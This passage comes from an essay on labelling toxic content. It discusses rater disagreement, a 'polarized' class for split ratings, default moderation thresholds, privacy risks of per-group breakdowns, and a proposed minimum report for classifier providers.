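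The team ordered the levels using two existing datasets with safety labels, and the share of unsafe items rose with each level. It also asked people to compare pairs of items. When the items were one level apart, people judged the higher-level item riskier 61.8 percent of the time, called it a tie 22.4 percent of the time, and judged the lower-level item riskier 16 percent of the time. When the items were two or more levels apart, people judged the lower-level item riskier about 6 percent of the time.

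The levels are therefore a reasonable guide to risk, at least when they are far apart. They are weaker evidence of dispute, because the test compared how risky the items were and didn't measure whether people disagreed about them. A single scale also can't distinguish a post that everyone finds mildly bad from one that a few people find terrible. For the images, the team discarded every item on which its two AI judges disagreed, so people who use those labels learn nothing about the contested cases.

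### A class for polarized posts

A category based on human ratings avoids some of these problems. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, imagine a post that 49 percent of raters call very toxic and the rest call clearly civil. Under majority rule its label is "civil", the same as for a post that every rater calls civil. They propose a third class for posts whose ratings form more than one peak.

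To measure this, they draw the ratings as a bar chart, start at the tallest bar and move outward in both directions. The polarization score is the largest rise from one bar to the next, divided by the height of the tallest bar. For post A, the tallest bar is the twelve 0s and the largest rise is from no 3s to five 4s, so the score is 5/12, or 0.42. Post B scores 0.82 and post C, the policy criticism, scores 0.11. Their natural cut-off is 0, which would label all three posts polarized, even though 18 of 20 people accept post C. A cut-off of 0.3 would exclude post C.

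They tested the extra class on news comments, Wikipedia discussions and a small set of posts. A classifier recognised polarized posts to some extent, with F1 scores between 46 and 58, and did better on them than on toxic posts. Removing polarized posts from the civil and toxic classes also made those classes easier to learn. Their average F1 score rose by 6 points on the small set and by 1 point on each of the other two.

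However, Pavlopoulos and Likas got that result by ignoring the third class when the classifier gave its answers and assigning every post to "civil" or "toxic". They mention the option of giving no verdict on polarized posts but did not test it. They also warn that ignoring such posts can reinforce bias, and suggest finding topics on which underrepresented groups disagree with others and recruiting more annotators from those groups.

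Their method for explaining polarization is less convincing when there are few ratings. It attributes a split to a characteristic such as gender if the ratings have several peaks overall but only one within each group. All five members gave post A a 4, which makes one peak. The outsiders gave it twelve 0s, no 1s and three 2s, which counts as two peaks, so the method would not attribute the split to group membership. Reporting that 100 percent of members and 20 percent of others objected is simpler and more informative.

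### Does passing on disagreement lead to better decisions?

The main argument for reporting disagreement is that different users have good reasons to act differently. A children's service might block anything that at least 20 percent of raters object to, which would remove posts A and B. A research archive of online abuse would want to keep both, with their ratings attached. If the provider sent only the majority verdict, the children's service would show the insult, and neither organisation could correct the mistake by changing a threshold.

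OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* acknowledges that majority votes can conflict with preserving minority opinions. It cites research in which models that preserved annotators' disagreements could also estimate how much people would disagree. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a successor to Perspective would be legitimate only if it preserved disagreements that vary systematically with the annotators' identity and the target.

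A provider can also report too much disagreement. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), which produced the ratings Chen and Lee used, found some disagreement on 85 percent of comments. If a "disputed" flag appeared whenever anyone dissented, it would be on most comments, and users would soon ignore it. To show the flag less often, the provider would have to set a threshold, which is again a decision rule applied on the users' behalf.

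Users may also discard the information. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that researchers repeatedly kept only the toxicity score and turned it into a yes/no label at an improvised threshold, often without reporting the threshold. Software defaults can have the same effect. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how Talk, a comment system for websites, used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter who exceeded it got a warning and a chance to rewrite, and a comment still above 0.8 went to a moderator. If the score is interpreted as the share of readers who object, this default requires broader agreement than majority rule does. The insult, at 0.40, would trigger neither a warning nor a review, and nobody would learn that two in five readers objected, because moderators saw scores only for comments above the threshold.

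These habits are a reason to give users a sensible default, but only a weak reason to give them less information. A careless user might ignore the extra information, but if the provider sends only a verdict, no user can use it.

Responsibility is a more serious difficulty. The provider knows who the raters were, what they saw and where they went wrong, whereas the owner of a small forum may know none of this and have no time to learn. If the forum leaves up a coded insult, the provider can point out that the owner chose the threshold, and the owner can reply that the score was low. Hartmann and Tonneau's team sees a similar shift in newer safety classifiers that take a written policy as input, because whoever writes the policy defines harm. A fair division would make the provider responsible for recommending a rule for each common use and publishing its error rates, including those for targeted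 groups, and make the user responsible for departing from that rule.

There is less evidence about what moderators do with such information. The jury-design experiment and the small trial of Venire suggest that it can change their choices, but neither study measured whether the targets of abuse were better protected. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning moderators to see a verdict, a soft label or a group breakdown for the same posts, then comparing their decisions with what members of the targeted groups wanted.

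### Privacy and small groups

The breakdown by group is the most informative row in the first table and the most dangerous to publish. Anyone who knows who took part can tell from "5 of 5 members objected" how each member voted. Omitting that line doesn't help if the provider still publishes that 8 of 20 people objected overall and 3 of 15 outsiders did, because readers can subtract to recover it. Annotators' answers about slurs can also expose their sexuality or religion if someone links several ratings to the same person. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between transparency and privacy in their own proposals. Publishing annotators' demographics makes bias easier to trace, but increases the personal data held about the people a leak would harm most.

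A common precaution is to publish figures only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten raters. That would hide the members' ratings of post A, and small groups would lose their protection. Recruiting more members would bring the group above the minimum and narrow the interval, but it costs more. Otherwise the provider could keep the ratings private and apply the user's rule itself. A platform might ask whether a majority of the targeted group objected and receive only "yes" or "no". If all five members objected, the "yes" would reveal that most of them did, but not that all five did.

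### A minimum report

A provider that wants users to be able to apply any of the rules discussed so far should report at least the following:

1. The question raters answered, the scale, and the score at which a rating counts as an objection.
2. How many people rated the item, how the provider recruited them, and what context they saw.
3. How many raters gave each score, with "unsure" answers counted separately. For post A, this is twelve 0s, three 2s and five 4s.
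4. The share who objected and its interval, which for post A is 40 percent (22 to 61).
5. The same figures for the targeted group, or a statement that no members rated the item or that the provider withheld their ratings for privacy.
6. Whether the figures come from people or from a model, and if from a model, its version, its date and how far its predictions miss.
7. A recommended rule for each common use, with its rates of over-blocking and under-protection.

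When a system has room for only two numbers per post, the best pair is probably the share of all raters who object and the share of the targeted group who object. These are 40 and 100 percent for the insult, and 55 and 0 percent for the joke.
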